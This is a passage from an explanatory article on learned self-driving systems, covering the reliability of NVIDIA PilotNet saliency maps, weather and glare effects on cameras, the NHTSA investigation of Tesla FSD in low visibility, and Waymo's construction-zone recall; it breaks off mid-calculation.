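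That conclusion goes too far. PilotNet only output a steering command, so it didn't have to distinguish a digger from a parked van. A large object with a dark base at the roadside resembles the parked cars in the training data, and a network that had learned to stay clear of those could respond to the digger in the same way. This would still be useful, since a hand-written car detector might have missed the digger. But the picture doesn't show whether the digger affected the steering or whether the steering was right. The statement about the training data is also hard to check, because in 2016 the engineers had labelled their recordings by road type, weather and driving manoeuvre, not by roadside objects.

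The 2016 account of the method also includes less favorable maps, from two networks that the group trained on 190,000 images from a public driving dataset. In one pair of consecutive frames, the lane line on the left disappears and the highlighted region moves to the line on the right. A car needs to be able to switch lines like this when paint is worn, but the steering error also jumped from −2.65 to 3.21 degrees, measured at the steering wheel. In another set of images, the map highlighted other cars instead of the lane markings, and one of the errors was nearly 8 degrees. In a sharp turn where the highlighted cue was poor, the error was more than 20 degrees.

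### How far to trust a saliency map

A map that highlights sensible things can easily mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as its learned parameters are replaced. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

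Some methods passed both tests, but the maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed when the parameters did and looked much like the output of an edge detector. Two other methods still showed the outline of a bird after the training of several layers had been undone. People who judged these maps by eye could easily have mistaken them for explanations.

Adebayo and colleagues do not list VisualBackProp as passing or failing, but its design partly shows how it would do. It uses only the convolutional layers, so scrambling the three fully connected layers that turn image features into a steering command would make the car steer nonsensically but leave the saliency map unchanged. The theory in *VisualBackProp* is consistent with this, since it measures how much each pixel contributes to the last convolutional layer, not to the steering. The map does, however, depend on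 what the convolutional layers have learned. In the same paper's maps from different stages of training, the highlighted regions gradually settle on the lane markings.

In *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021) trained an electric wheelchair to drive round an indoor course and made the same objection about the fully connected layers. They extended the method to include those layers. Their map then highlighted a stop sign, as they had hoped, but also some objects on a shelf near a corner. They considered this reasonable because a person might use the same objects as a guide. But a wheelchair that relies on objects on a shelf to know when to turn may go wrong if someone moves them.

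### Moving the highlighted regions

Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA supplemented the maps with an experiment on 200 images. They divided each image into two parts, one containing the highlighted regions, extended by 30 pixels on all sides, and the other containing the rest. They then moved one part sideways while keeping the other still, and recorded how much the network's 1/r changed.

Moving the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the distance moved, and by nearly as much as moving the whole image. Moving only the background changed it much less. This is better evidence than a map, because the altered image passes through the entire network, including the layers that the map leaves out. It shows that the highlighted regions controlled most of the steering in a typical test image.

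Several problems with the test prevent a stronger conclusion. The engineers do not say how much of each image they moved. Thirty pixels can be a lot, since the input to early PilotNet was only about 65 pixels high. If the extended regions covered most of the road, moving them would naturally have a large effect. A fair comparison would also have moved randomly chosen regions of the same size. The extended regions also contain more than one object, so if a parked car and the kerb beside it move together, the test can't show which mattered.

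The results are medians, so the background could have had a large effect in, say, 60 of the 200 images without changing the plotted line much. The engineers do not say how many of the images showed unmarked roads.

### Cues that predict steering but do not cause it

Even a perfect shift test would show only which cues the network uses, and those may be the wrong ones. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so a network could learn to brake when the light is on. That is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking. Covering the dashboard would make the network drive better, even though it would have less information.

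Ordinary tests on recordings don't reveal this mistake, because the light predicts braking just as well in recordings held out for testing. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. It compared a network that received the car's recent path as input with one that did not. The network with the path predicted the human driver's actions better on held-out recordings but drove worse, averaging 2.94 interventions and 6.49 collisions, while the other averaged 1.30 and 3.38. The collision counts varied widely, so the difference in interventions is more convincing. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern of low error on recorded data and poor driving.

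DAVE-2 used one frame at a time, so it could not copy the car's recent movements, but scenery can also cause steering errors. Bojarski and colleagues report that the car no longer stayed in its lanes after the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the CES course in January 2017. The lanes were still there, so the network had most likely learned to steer partly by the fence because, as in the earlier example, the fence and the lane had always moved together. A shift test before the change would probably have confirmed that the fence helped control the steering, but not that this was a mistake.

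De Haan and colleagues propose finding the right cues by changing one at a time and asking what the expert would do. For example, a human driver would not brake because someone had switched on the dashboard light by hand. Alternatively, they propose letting policies that rely on different cues drive, and keeping the ones that drive well. In its shift test, NVIDIA changed the cues but observed only the network's response, not a human driver's. A similar experiment for an unmarked road would remove the parked cars from a street and check that both the human and the network still keep to the same side.

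Grass edges are probably a good cue by this standard, because people also steer by them. Parked cars are less reliable, because they mark the edge of the road only while people park there, and a long gap in the row could look like a wider road.

### From steering commands to labelled lane edges

By 2020, NVIDIA no longer relied on steering data to teach PilotNet to find the road. Human labellers marked the two edges of the lane, and PilotNet had to predict the lane centre, defined as the line halfway between them. Bojarski and colleagues explain that other labellers checked this work. The engineers also ran a trained PilotNet on the new recordings, and the most experienced labellers rechecked the labels that differed greatly from its predicted path.

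PilotNet also gained a new output, the boundaries of the lane, which it predicted even where no lines were painted. Other companies could use these boundaries to plan their own paths. In 2016 the group had stressed that nobody had trained DAVE-2 to detect the outline of a road. Four years later, PilotNet was still a single network that went from pixels to a path, but people were marking lane edges for it to learn, so its training now included a human definition of a lane.

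A passenger or an engineer can see a predicted boundary on a screen and notice that it is wrong before the car steers by it. Predicting boundaries also weakens the link between the scenery and the individual driver's habits. But on an unmarked road the labels depend on judgement. On a narrow street where two cars can barely pass, many people drive in the middle and move over when someone comes towards them. A labeller has to decide whether such a street has one lane or two, and the network learns that decision.

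The labellers also tagged recordings by road type, including "unmarked road". NVIDIA could therefore have measured how often PilotNet failed on such roads, but neither the 2016 nor the 2020 paper gives a figure. The 2020 paper describes individual examples, including a snow-covered road in New Jersey where PilotNet did "a credible job".

### Unfamiliar roads in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence mostly concerns unfamiliar roads, which may or may not have lane markings. The largest demonstration is by Wayve, a British company whose driving policies work without detailed maps. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that one model drove in 90 cities in 90 days without retraining. A February 2026 company announcement, published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, puts the number at more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan.

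The announcement calls these drives "zero-shot", which it defines as having no "city-specific fine-tuning before deployment". Under that definition, the model could still have been trained on data from the city. City AM's *Wayve*, a newspaper report about the company's London taxis, goes further and says that Wayve did not collect local data first. Wayve slides by Simone Fabris suggest otherwise for the first part of the tour. They appear to put only 14 percent of the cities, including Varese in Italy, in the group with no training data, and another 47 percent, including Seattle, in a group with limited data from partners. The rest would then have been better represented. Driving in Varese does test transfer to a new city, but the headline number of cities overstates how many such tests there were.

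Wayve's earlier results from the United States are more informative because they include a comparison. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the model did worse without American data, improved fivefold after 100 hours of it, and showed a 40-fold improvement after another 400 hours. Autonomous Vehicle International describes the final level as approaching that in Britain. If both are right, the first American drives were at least 40 times worse than those in Britain on whatever measure Wayve used. Traffic rules and the side of the road also differed, so the gap reflects more than road-finding. Still, it shows that a policy can drive in a new country and be far less reliable there. The reports give only relative figures, so we can't tell from them how often a driver had to take over before or after the extra training.

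Outside researchers have tested a model from openpilot, the driver-assistance software made by the American company comma.ai. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes running the model in a closed-loop simulation, in which its own steering changes what it sees next. The model kept its lane and followed other cars but could not turn at intersections, much like DAVE-2 ten years earlier. Before further training, it failed to hold the right sideways position 2.5 to 3.8 times as often as it collided with something in front. Most of the later improvement came from examples of correcting such errors. The results do not separate marked from unmarked roads, so they cannot show whether missing paint caused any of the failures.

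Academic tests in simulation have produced different results on how much unfamiliar surroundings matter. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports comparable overall scores in unseen and familiar scenes. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, found that seven recent driving models had learned shortcuts that failed in new situations. Both findings can be true, because an unseen street may still resemble the streets in the training data. *Fail2Drive* introduces 17 new classes of scenario, with changes to the scene's layout and appearance and to the behaviour of other road users.

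*UnsDrive* (2026) comes closer to roads without lines. It measures how often policies complete a route in a simulated mine, where the terrain is rough and lanes are irregular. But the training data come from the same simulator, so the test shows only how well policies drive on a kind of unstructured road they have trained on.

*Fail2Drive* has a better design for isolating the effect of missing paint, although it was built for other purposes. Gerstenecker and colleagues pair each altered route with a normal version, so that any difference in the result comes from the alteration. A simulator could likewise remove the lane markings from a street and leave the kerbs, grass and parked cars unchanged.

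## Rain, darkness and glare

Bad weather and bad light degrade the camera image before it reaches the network. Even on a street with fresh paint and clean kerbs, the image may contain none of the cues that a policy has correctly learned to use.

### What happens to the picture

Darkness mainly makes the picture noisier. A pixel measures brightness by collecting photons, or particles of light, during the exposure. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies even when the scene stays the same. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the typical variation is √N. In daylight it might collect 10,000, give or take 100, which is 1 percent. At night it might collect 100, give or take 10, which is 10 percent. A dark tyre on the road may differ from the asphalt in brightness by only 5 percent, so it would be obvious in the daytime picture but lost in the noise at night.

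A network can reduce the noise in a night image by averaging over many pixels. This helps with a lane line, which covers a long strip of the image, but much less with a small object far ahead. A car that follows its lane well at night may therefore still miss an object lying in the lane.

A longer exposure collects more light but blurs whatever moves across the picture. At 100 km/h, a car travels 56 centimetres during a 20-millisecond exposure. In that time, a post 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side shifts by about 0.9 degrees, or almost four pixels at early PilotNet's resolution. A one-millisecond exposure would blur it by less than a fifth of a pixel.

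Glare can saturate a camera's pixels. Each pixel holds a limited charge, and once it is full it gives its maximum value whatever is in front of it. A shorter exposure can prevent this, but noise then hides the shaded parts of the road. Light also scatters inside the lens and on a dirty windscreen, which brightens parts of the picture that the sun does not cover. Suppose a lane line has a brightness of 150 and the asphalt 50. Their contrast, the difference divided by the sum, is 0.5. If scattered light adds 400 to both, the contrast falls to 0.1.

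In rain, each drop on the windscreen acts as a lens that distorts or blurs the scene behind it. Wipers clear the drops, but spray from a lorry can cover the glass again between two strokes. DAVE-2 worked from single frames, so it could not use earlier frames to fill in what a drop hid.

Water also makes the road surface act partly as a mirror. The surface reflects the car's own headlight beam onward instead of scattering it back, so the asphalt and the paint both look darker and the markings are harder to see. It also reflects street lamps and oncoming headlights as long bright streaks that look like extra markings beside the real ones.

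Fog and dust remove contrast with distance. If V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast is left, then

contrast at distance d = original contrast × e^(−3d/V)

When visibility is 100 metres, an object keeps 55 percent of its contrast at 20 metres and 22 percent at 50 metres. The road just in front of the car still looks fairly normal, so a policy can keep steering smoothly even when it has almost no information about what lies further ahead.

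### How far ahead a car has to see

A car that travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes at a constant rate a needs this distance to stop:

distance = v × t + v² / 2a

At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, a car travels 28 metres during a one-second reaction time. On a dry road with braking of 7 m/s², it needs another 55 metres, so it stops after about 83 metres. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it stops after about 124 metres.

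Headlights often don't light the road far enough ahead for a driver to stop for an obstacle at highway speed. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, published ratings of the headlights on 31 midsize cars. It estimated that a driver with the best low beams could stop in time when travelling at up to 70 mph (113 km/h), while a driver with the worst could do so only at up to 35 mph (56 km/h).

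If a car can recognise a dark object 50 metres ahead, it has to drive below about 59 km/h on the wet road to stop in time. At 100 km/h it would cover 28 of the 50 metres before the brakes took effect, and it would hit the object at about 88 km/h.

| Distance the car can see | Highest safe speed, dry road | Highest safe speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 47 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 50 m | 73 km/h | 59 km/h |
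| 100 m | 112 km/h | 88 km/h |

NVIDIA's films of rain and darkness contain little evidence about any of this. DAVE-2 only steered, and keeping to a lane doesn't require seeing nearly as far ahead as stopping for an obstacle does. Many people drive too fast at night to stop within the range of their headlights, and a policy that learned to control speed by imitating them would learn the same habit.

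### Rain and sun in the training data

NVIDIA's 2016 paper on DAVE-2 states that the recordings covered clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and rainy weather, by day and by night. In some, the sun was low enough to glare off the road and scatter in the windscreen. The paper does not give the number of hours recorded in any of these conditions. In the later and much larger collection that Bojarski and colleagues described in 2020, human labellers tagged each stretch of road as dry or wet, so the engineers could control how much wet driving the network trained on.

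NVIDIA's augmentation shifted and rotated the view but did not change the weather, so real recordings of different weather mattered. DAVE-2's normalisation was fixed, so it brightened a dark image no more than any other. Unless the camera's exposure control compensated, the network had to learn what roads look like at night from images recorded at night.

NVIDIA set up a closed course in Las Vegas just before Christmas 2016, during an unusual spell of rain, and tuned its car on recordings made there. The car drove worse once the sun came out.

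Sunshine, usually considered easier than rain, was the distribution shift for a network tuned on a wet, overcast course. If the network was built on the group's earlier recordings, it had also trained on sunny roads elsewhere, but that evidently did not prevent its performance from declining.

Shadows may have been part of the problem. In late December the midday sun in Las Vegas is only about 30 degrees above the horizon, so a two-metre fence casts a shadow about 3.5 metres long. Its straight edge looks rather like the edge of a road, and the shadow moves during the day. Bojarski and colleagues do not say whether the car followed such edges.

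Then, as the show approached, the fencing and banners changed, which made the car leave its lanes. The engineers recorded more data with different light and different objects around the track, and retrained PilotNet on site. It then drove well for the whole event. Because the new data varied both the light and the objects, we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

The repair was quick, but it worked because engineers saw the failures on a closed course before the show opened and could record the new conditions exactly where the car would drive. Engineers don't get to test a car and collect data in advance for the exact place and conditions it will meet on an ordinary road.

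Bojarski and colleagues report that the earlier model car, DAVE, seemed to drive towards the sun whenever it was low and in view. They offer no explanation. DAVE may have learned to steer into gaps between obstacles and, because gaps often show bright sky, towards whatever was brightest. An error like this is more dangerous than noise because a false cue pushes the steering the same way in every frame, while noise pushes it in both directions and partly cancels out.

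By 2020, PilotNet's engineers were cropping each image at the horizon because the sky "has little bearing on driving". This removes the sun from the image, but not its reflection on a wet road or the light it scatters across the lens.

### Tests with films and artificial weather

Like NVIDIA, the start-up Drive.ai showed a learned car in bad conditions. In February 2017 the company, founded by former graduate students from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, released a film of its car in a city on a rainy night. *Watch What Happens When a Self-Driving Car Encounters Rain at Night* (Korosec, 2017) describes a narrow street with parked cars, glare from oncoming traffic, a broken traffic light, and a busy four-way stop where another vehicle cut in front. The company said the car drove itself throughout.

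The film combines rain, darkness and glare, which NVIDIA's early films mostly showed separately. Like them, it is limited as evidence because the company chose what to publish. Even NVIDIA's later 1,300-kilometre highway trip mixed stretches of heavy rain and night driving with easier ones.

A controlled test changes the weather and keeps everything else the same. In *DeepTest* (2018), Tian, Pei and colleagues did this by digitally altering camera frames from a public driving challenge run by the online school Udacity, for example by changing the brightness, blurring them or adding fog and rain. They then compared each network's steering on the original and altered frames.

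With this method, nobody has to work out the correct steering angle for the altered picture. Fog does not move the road, so the angle should stay nearly the same, and a large change counts as an error. Tian and colleagues found thousands of such errors in three of the best networks from the challenge, and many of the errors could have led to a crash. Retraining on altered images reduced one network's error by up to 46 percent.

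These results show that even when a network scores well on ordinary images, its steering can depend heavily on the weather in the image. They don't give a failure rate on the road. The networks were early, the rain was artificial, and a car that steers wrongly for one frame may correct itself in the next. The test also simulates fog only by changing the picture, but a good driver would slow down in real fog.

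In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models, a newer kind of model that takes in images and produces text. They asked the models more than 20,000 questions about driving scenes. The models received either clean images or images with one of 15 kinds of damage, including darkness, fog, rain and water on the lens. In another condition, they received no image.

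The models often gave plausible answers even when the picture was badly damaged or missing, because they could guess from the wording of the question and from general knowledge about roads. Driving policies that explain themselves in words could mislead in the same way, since a sentence about slowing down for the car ahead sounds equally sensible whether the model saw a car or assumed one. The test did not measure how often a vision-language policy would crash in the rain, because the models only answered questions and did not steer.

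Realistic bad weather is difficult to simulate. Bojarski and colleagues note that glare and fine road textures can affect real driving and are hard to reproduce in an artificial scene. NVIDIA therefore tested PilotNet in altered recordings of real drives, which contain real rain and glare. However, its engineers could not turn a daytime recording into a night-time one, so they could compare the same road in daylight and darkness only if someone had driven it in both.

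### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Many developers deal with poor visibility by adding sensors other than cameras. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and relative speed of whatever reflects them. Lidar uses laser light in a similar way to produce a detailed three-dimensional picture. Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021, and its driver-assistance system now relies on cameras alone.

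Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two arguments that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made for relying on cameras. He wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the ratio of useful signal to noise. He also argued that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the only route to a general solution. Cost also matters. Lidar is more expensive than radar, and Musk has dismissed it as unnecessary, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

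The argument about noise is correct for some ways of combining sensors. Suppose the camera's distance estimates are typically wrong by 0.5 metres and the radar's by 2 metres, and their errors are independent. A plain average of the two is then wrong by about 1 metre, which is worse than the camera alone. Weighting each sensor by its reliability reduces the error to about 0.49 metres, slightly better than the camera alone. So radar may well have made Tesla's software worse in 2021, but it does not follow that a car is better off without it.

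The weights given to the camera and radar matter much more in fog. If the camera's error grows to 10 metres while the radar's stays at 2, the combined estimate is wrong by about 9.4 metres with the old fair-weather weights, but by just under 2 with correct new ones. A second sensor therefore helps only if the system can tell that the camera has become unreliable.

The comparison with humans is weaker. People drive with their eyes, but they also crash in fog and when driving into low sun. Their example shows that vision can be enough to drive about as well as a person does, but not that it is enough in conditions where people can't see either. Jalopnik asks why a carmaker would refuse technology that perceives some things better than humans can.

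Car radar loses little of its signal in fog because its waves are typically about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet. Lidar supplies its own light and works well in complete darkness, but fog and spray scatter its laser beam much as they scatter a headlight beam. Jalopnik's claim that poor visibility has little effect on lidar is therefore too generous.

Radar cannot detect lane markings or the colour of a traffic light, so it would not have helped DAVE-2 find a lane in the rain, though it could have helped a car detect a stationary vehicle in that lane. Playtech's Romanian report *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* also mentions false reflections and misidentified objects, and notes that engineers have to combine radar carefully with other data.

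PilotNet used one camera, but NVIDIA's group never recommended driving with only one. Each car in the group's large recording fleet carried three lidars and eight radars, and Bojarski and colleagues suggest making an approach like PilotNet one component of a system with more sensors and maps. Even the Lincoln used in 2016 probably had some help from radar, because most adaptive cruise controls use it.

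### How a car can notice that it sees badly

Degradation detection identifies when the sensors no longer see well enough, then warns the driver or stops the car. It can measure properties of the image, such as the share of saturated pixels, the sharpness of edges or the contrast at different distances. It can also check whether two cameras covering the same area agree, or whether a vehicle that was clearly visible a moment ago has suddenly vanished.

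Some camera faults are hard to detect from the image. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* (2026) describes condensation between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover, which the system sometimes misses. A thin, even film lowers the contrast just as light mist outside does, so software may have difficulty telling the two apart. It doesn't need to tell them apart to issue a warning, since the camera's view is poor in both cases.

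Researchers have also developed more general methods that flag unfamiliar input. One uses an ensemble, a group of networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting points. The networks agree where the data taught them what to do and tend to disagree elsewhere. Suppose that five of them look at a familiar bend and produce these values of 1/r:

0.010, 0.011, 0.009, 0.010, 0.010

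In heavy glare on the same bend, they might produce

0.002, 0.021, −0.008, 0.013, 0.022

The average is 0.010 in both cases, so a car that steered by the average alone would behave identically. But the standard deviation is about 18 times larger in the glare, which the car can treat as a sign that its steering estimate is unreliable. The method needs five times the computation of a single network, and it fails when all the networks have learned the same wrong cue. For example, five networks trained beside the same fence in Las Vegas could all have learned to follow it and produced the same steering output.

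Another method uses reconstruction error. Engineers train a separate network to compress an image into a small set of numbers and rebuild it from them:

reconstruction error = average of (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)²

The network learns to rebuild the kinds of pictures in its training data, so a large error suggests that the current picture is unusual. This check can fail when a driver most needs a warning. A foggy road is mostly smooth grey and a saturated patch is plain white, and both are easy to rebuild, so the error could be lower than on a clear day.

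A car also needs to check for both unfamiliar images and poor ones, because an image can be one without being the other. The sunny course in Las Vegas was unfamiliar to the rain-tuned network, though the view was clear. A network trained on thousands of hours of fog may be unable to detect a stopped car in it, even though fog is familiar to it.

The warning must also come early enough. Suppose a car at 100 km/h on a wet road takes 1 second to detect that the sun has blinded it and half a second to sound an alert. The driver then takes 2.5 seconds to look up, understand and start braking. The car covers 111 metres in those 4 seconds and another 96 metres while braking, about 207 metres in total. A system that waits until it detects an obstacle 50 metres away would warn the driver too late, so the poor view itself has to trigger the warning.

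Early warnings that the view is too poor for self-driving are often false. A detector might check the view once a minute, catch 95 percent of the minutes when it really is too poor, and raise a false alarm in 1 percent of the others. If the view is too poor in 1 minute out of 1,000, then over 100,000 minutes the detector gives 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so more than nine out of ten are false. Drivers soon learn to ignore such a system. Raising the threshold for a warning reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more of the dangerous minutes or reacts to them later.

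### The US investigation of Tesla

The best evidence on degradation detection in cars on public roads comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In October 2024, four crashes in poor visibility prompted the agency to begin a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of the driver-assistance system Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (FSD). By the time it closed this stage on 18 March 2026, the agency had identified nine such crashes, in which one person died and another was injured.

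NHTSA's closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, with late or missing warnings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar is good at measuring the distance to a vehicle ahead, so these crashes are the strongest practical argument for fitting it, but they don't prove that it would have helped, because nobody has rerun them with radar.

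The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under the federal reporting order on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the degradation detection the next day. Tesla's analysis was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, and the company did not claim that it would have made a difference in the other six. Jalopnik reported that the update would have affected three, which is more definite than what Tesla told the agency.

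On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which it estimates covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the first stage. The agency's concern now extended to the updated detection system as well as the original. Investigators were also looking at six more recent incidents and did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

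NHTSA's investigation is narrower than some headlines suggest. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency's letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear". It adds that wipers may clear general rain, headlights may clear darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. The investigation is therefore mainly about fog, airborne dust and strong glare, and provides little evidence of how FSD drives on an ordinary wet night.

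The investigation also covers every version of FSD. Tesla moved its customers to an end-to-end network only in 2024, so the fatal crash, at least, involved an older design with more separate parts. The investigation is better evidence about camera-only driving and warnings than about end-to-end learning.

The nine crashes among 3.2 million cars can't be turned into a crash rate, because the distance FSD has driven in fog or glare is unknown. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, but a proper comparison would need mileage by weather. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently finding all relevant crashes, and investigators believe this could have led to under-reporting.

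As part of its response, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed "direct photon-counting", and that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Tesla has not explained the term in enough detail to check the claim, and NHTSA has asked for a technical description. If it means that the network receives raw sensor values instead of a processed picture, it could help. A processed picture often has 256 levels of brightness, while a sensor may record 4,096 or more, so the raw values can preserve faint differences on a dark road. But no processing can recover detail from a saturated pixel, or light that dust has scattered away before it reaches the lens.

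Tesla claimed more for FSD in public than in its analysis of the crashes. The letter lists a post in which Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. It also lists a post in which Tesla said that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. NHTSA asked whether each statement was accurate and whether it implied that FSD is more capable than it is. This matters for safety because a driver who believes such a post may watch the road less carefully in fog.

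According to the letter, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. This is worrying because a yellow message with no sound is easy to miss, and FSD depends on a human who may have only seconds to take over. Too many false alarms would be an understandable reason for the change, and NHTSA separately asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. NHTSA has also asked Tesla why it changed the alert and for any studies of the effect on drivers.

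The letter also requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Playtech's report sensibly draws no conclusion from the title, since the document isn't public and the title could be literal, ironic or about one specific situation. Electrek reported that Tesla removed radar against its engineers' advice, which would fit a literal reading but doesn't confirm it.

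Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on the upgrade of the investigation, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026), or to the Associated Press. Most of its answers to the regulator are also hidden from the public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for the case were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

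Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on the individual crashes, photon counting and the radar document. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. The agency usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek, which would mean by September 2027. It can then close the case or seek a recall.

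### When the car should not drive on

Extra sensors would not solve every problem with water. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, uses lidar and radar as well as cameras. On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, one of its cars drove into a flooded lane. Nobody was on board and nobody was hurt. Geo News (2026) reported that the company recalled about 3,800 robotaxis in May because they could enter flooded roads with higher speed limits.

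A flooded road is difficult because the depth of the water is hard to see. Still water looks flat to a camera, so from a distance a puddle three centimetres deep can look much the same as a flood 60 centimetres deep. Neither lidar nor radar on a car is designed to measure the depth. Human drivers judge it from other evidence, such as how much of a kerb or a parked car's wheels is visible, whether the road dips and how hard it has been raining.

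The car then has to decide whether to go on, and a driverless car has no one on board to decide for it. If it stops for all standing water, it will block traffic at harmless puddles after every storm, but if it follows other cars, it may follow one into a flood. At higher speeds it also has to decide from further away, with less evidence.

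## Construction zones

In a construction zone, a self-driving car needs to be able to follow a path and understand closures. Path-following means steering between cones or barriers without hitting them. Understanding closures means working out that a lane or ramp is shut, that the old markings no longer apply, or that a worker's signal overrides them. The car needs this second ability because a lane that a road crew has closed can still be dry, smooth and empty.

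### The site in the BB8 film

NVIDIA's film of September 2016 is evidence only of path-following. In its description of the film, copied on VoiceTube, NVIDIA stresses that the car got through the construction site without specialised detectors for cones or other objects. That is believable, because a row of cones can guide a steering network in the same way as a grass edge, without the network needing a category for cones. This is an advantage because road crews also use drums, boards, concrete barriers and parked lorries, and a programmer who tries to list them all will probably forget one.

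The people who drove the twenty or so example runs had presumably worked out which way was open. If so, every recording showed a car on the correct path, and the network only had to reproduce it. To show that BB8 could tell which path was closed, NVIDIA would have had to close the familiar path and open another, or leave a gap that led the wrong way. Its description mentions no such test. The movable obstacles at CES in 2017 have the same limitation, since a car has to steer round a barrier in its path whether or not the barrier marks a closure. The saliency map that highlighted a construction vehicle doesn't show how the network interpreted the vehicle.

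### A gap wide enough for a car

Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h) at night in the left lane of an American freeway. A crew has closed the right lane for resurfacing and placed cones along the line between the two lanes. The federal manual on road signs and markings allows up to 130 feet (40 metres) between cones at this speed. A lorry ahead brakes. The right lane is empty, and its old painted lines are still visible.

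Moving into the right lane is easy. The car has to shift 3.7 metres sideways, and it can do so over 80 metres with two equal bends of 40 metres each:

1/r = 3.7 / 40² ≈ 0.0023

On this path, a car two metres wide and five metres long takes about 31 metres to cross the line of cones, so it fits through the 40-metre gap. Its sideways acceleration is about 2 m/s², which is firm but well within what tyres can provide. Judged only on path-following, the manoeuvre succeeds, because the car misses the lorry and every cone and ends up in the middle of a marked lane.

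The car is also driving towards the road crew. If an unlit paving machine stands 400 metres further on, the car reaches it in 14 seconds. If the car recognises the machine from 50 metres away, takes a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it will hit the machine at about 85 km/h.

A policy that follows open road would drive through a gap in the cones, because the camera image there shows very little to stop it. A row of cones parallel to the lane marks a boundary but does not show which side is closed. A car in the closed right lane has the cones on its left, just as it would if the left lane were closed instead. Most of the information about which side to use comes earlier, from a sign announcing the closure, a lighted arrow pointing left, and a slanting row of cones that gradually cuts off the right lane. A driver remembers these, but DAVE-2 and PilotNet worked from single frames,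 so the arrow could no longer affect the steering once it had left the picture.

Training on squared steering error would barely penalize this mistake, because a 1/r of 0.0023 adds little to the error, as with a gentle highway curve.

Recovering after entering a closed lane is also harder than correcting a small drift. The car has to cross back through the cones into faster traffic, or stop among machinery and wait, and recordings of human driving contain few examples of either.

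### Thirteen entries in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo's driverless taxis have made this mistake on real freeways. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that used its fifth-generation driving system and could drive on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the incidents, amended on 2 July. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off the adjacent lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction.

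Press accounts give different dates for the recall partly because it had several stages. Waymo's safety board decided on it on 8 June. The regulator, NHTSA, acknowledged the company's report on 17 June in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), which gives the report's date as 12 June.

Waymo gave two causes, and said that one or both could apply. Its software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. These are different faults, but they can produce the same path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software compares the costs of two actions. Braking hard behind the lorry costs 6, and driving into a closed lane costs 20, multiplied by the probability that the lane really is closed:

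expected cost of entering = P(closed) × 20

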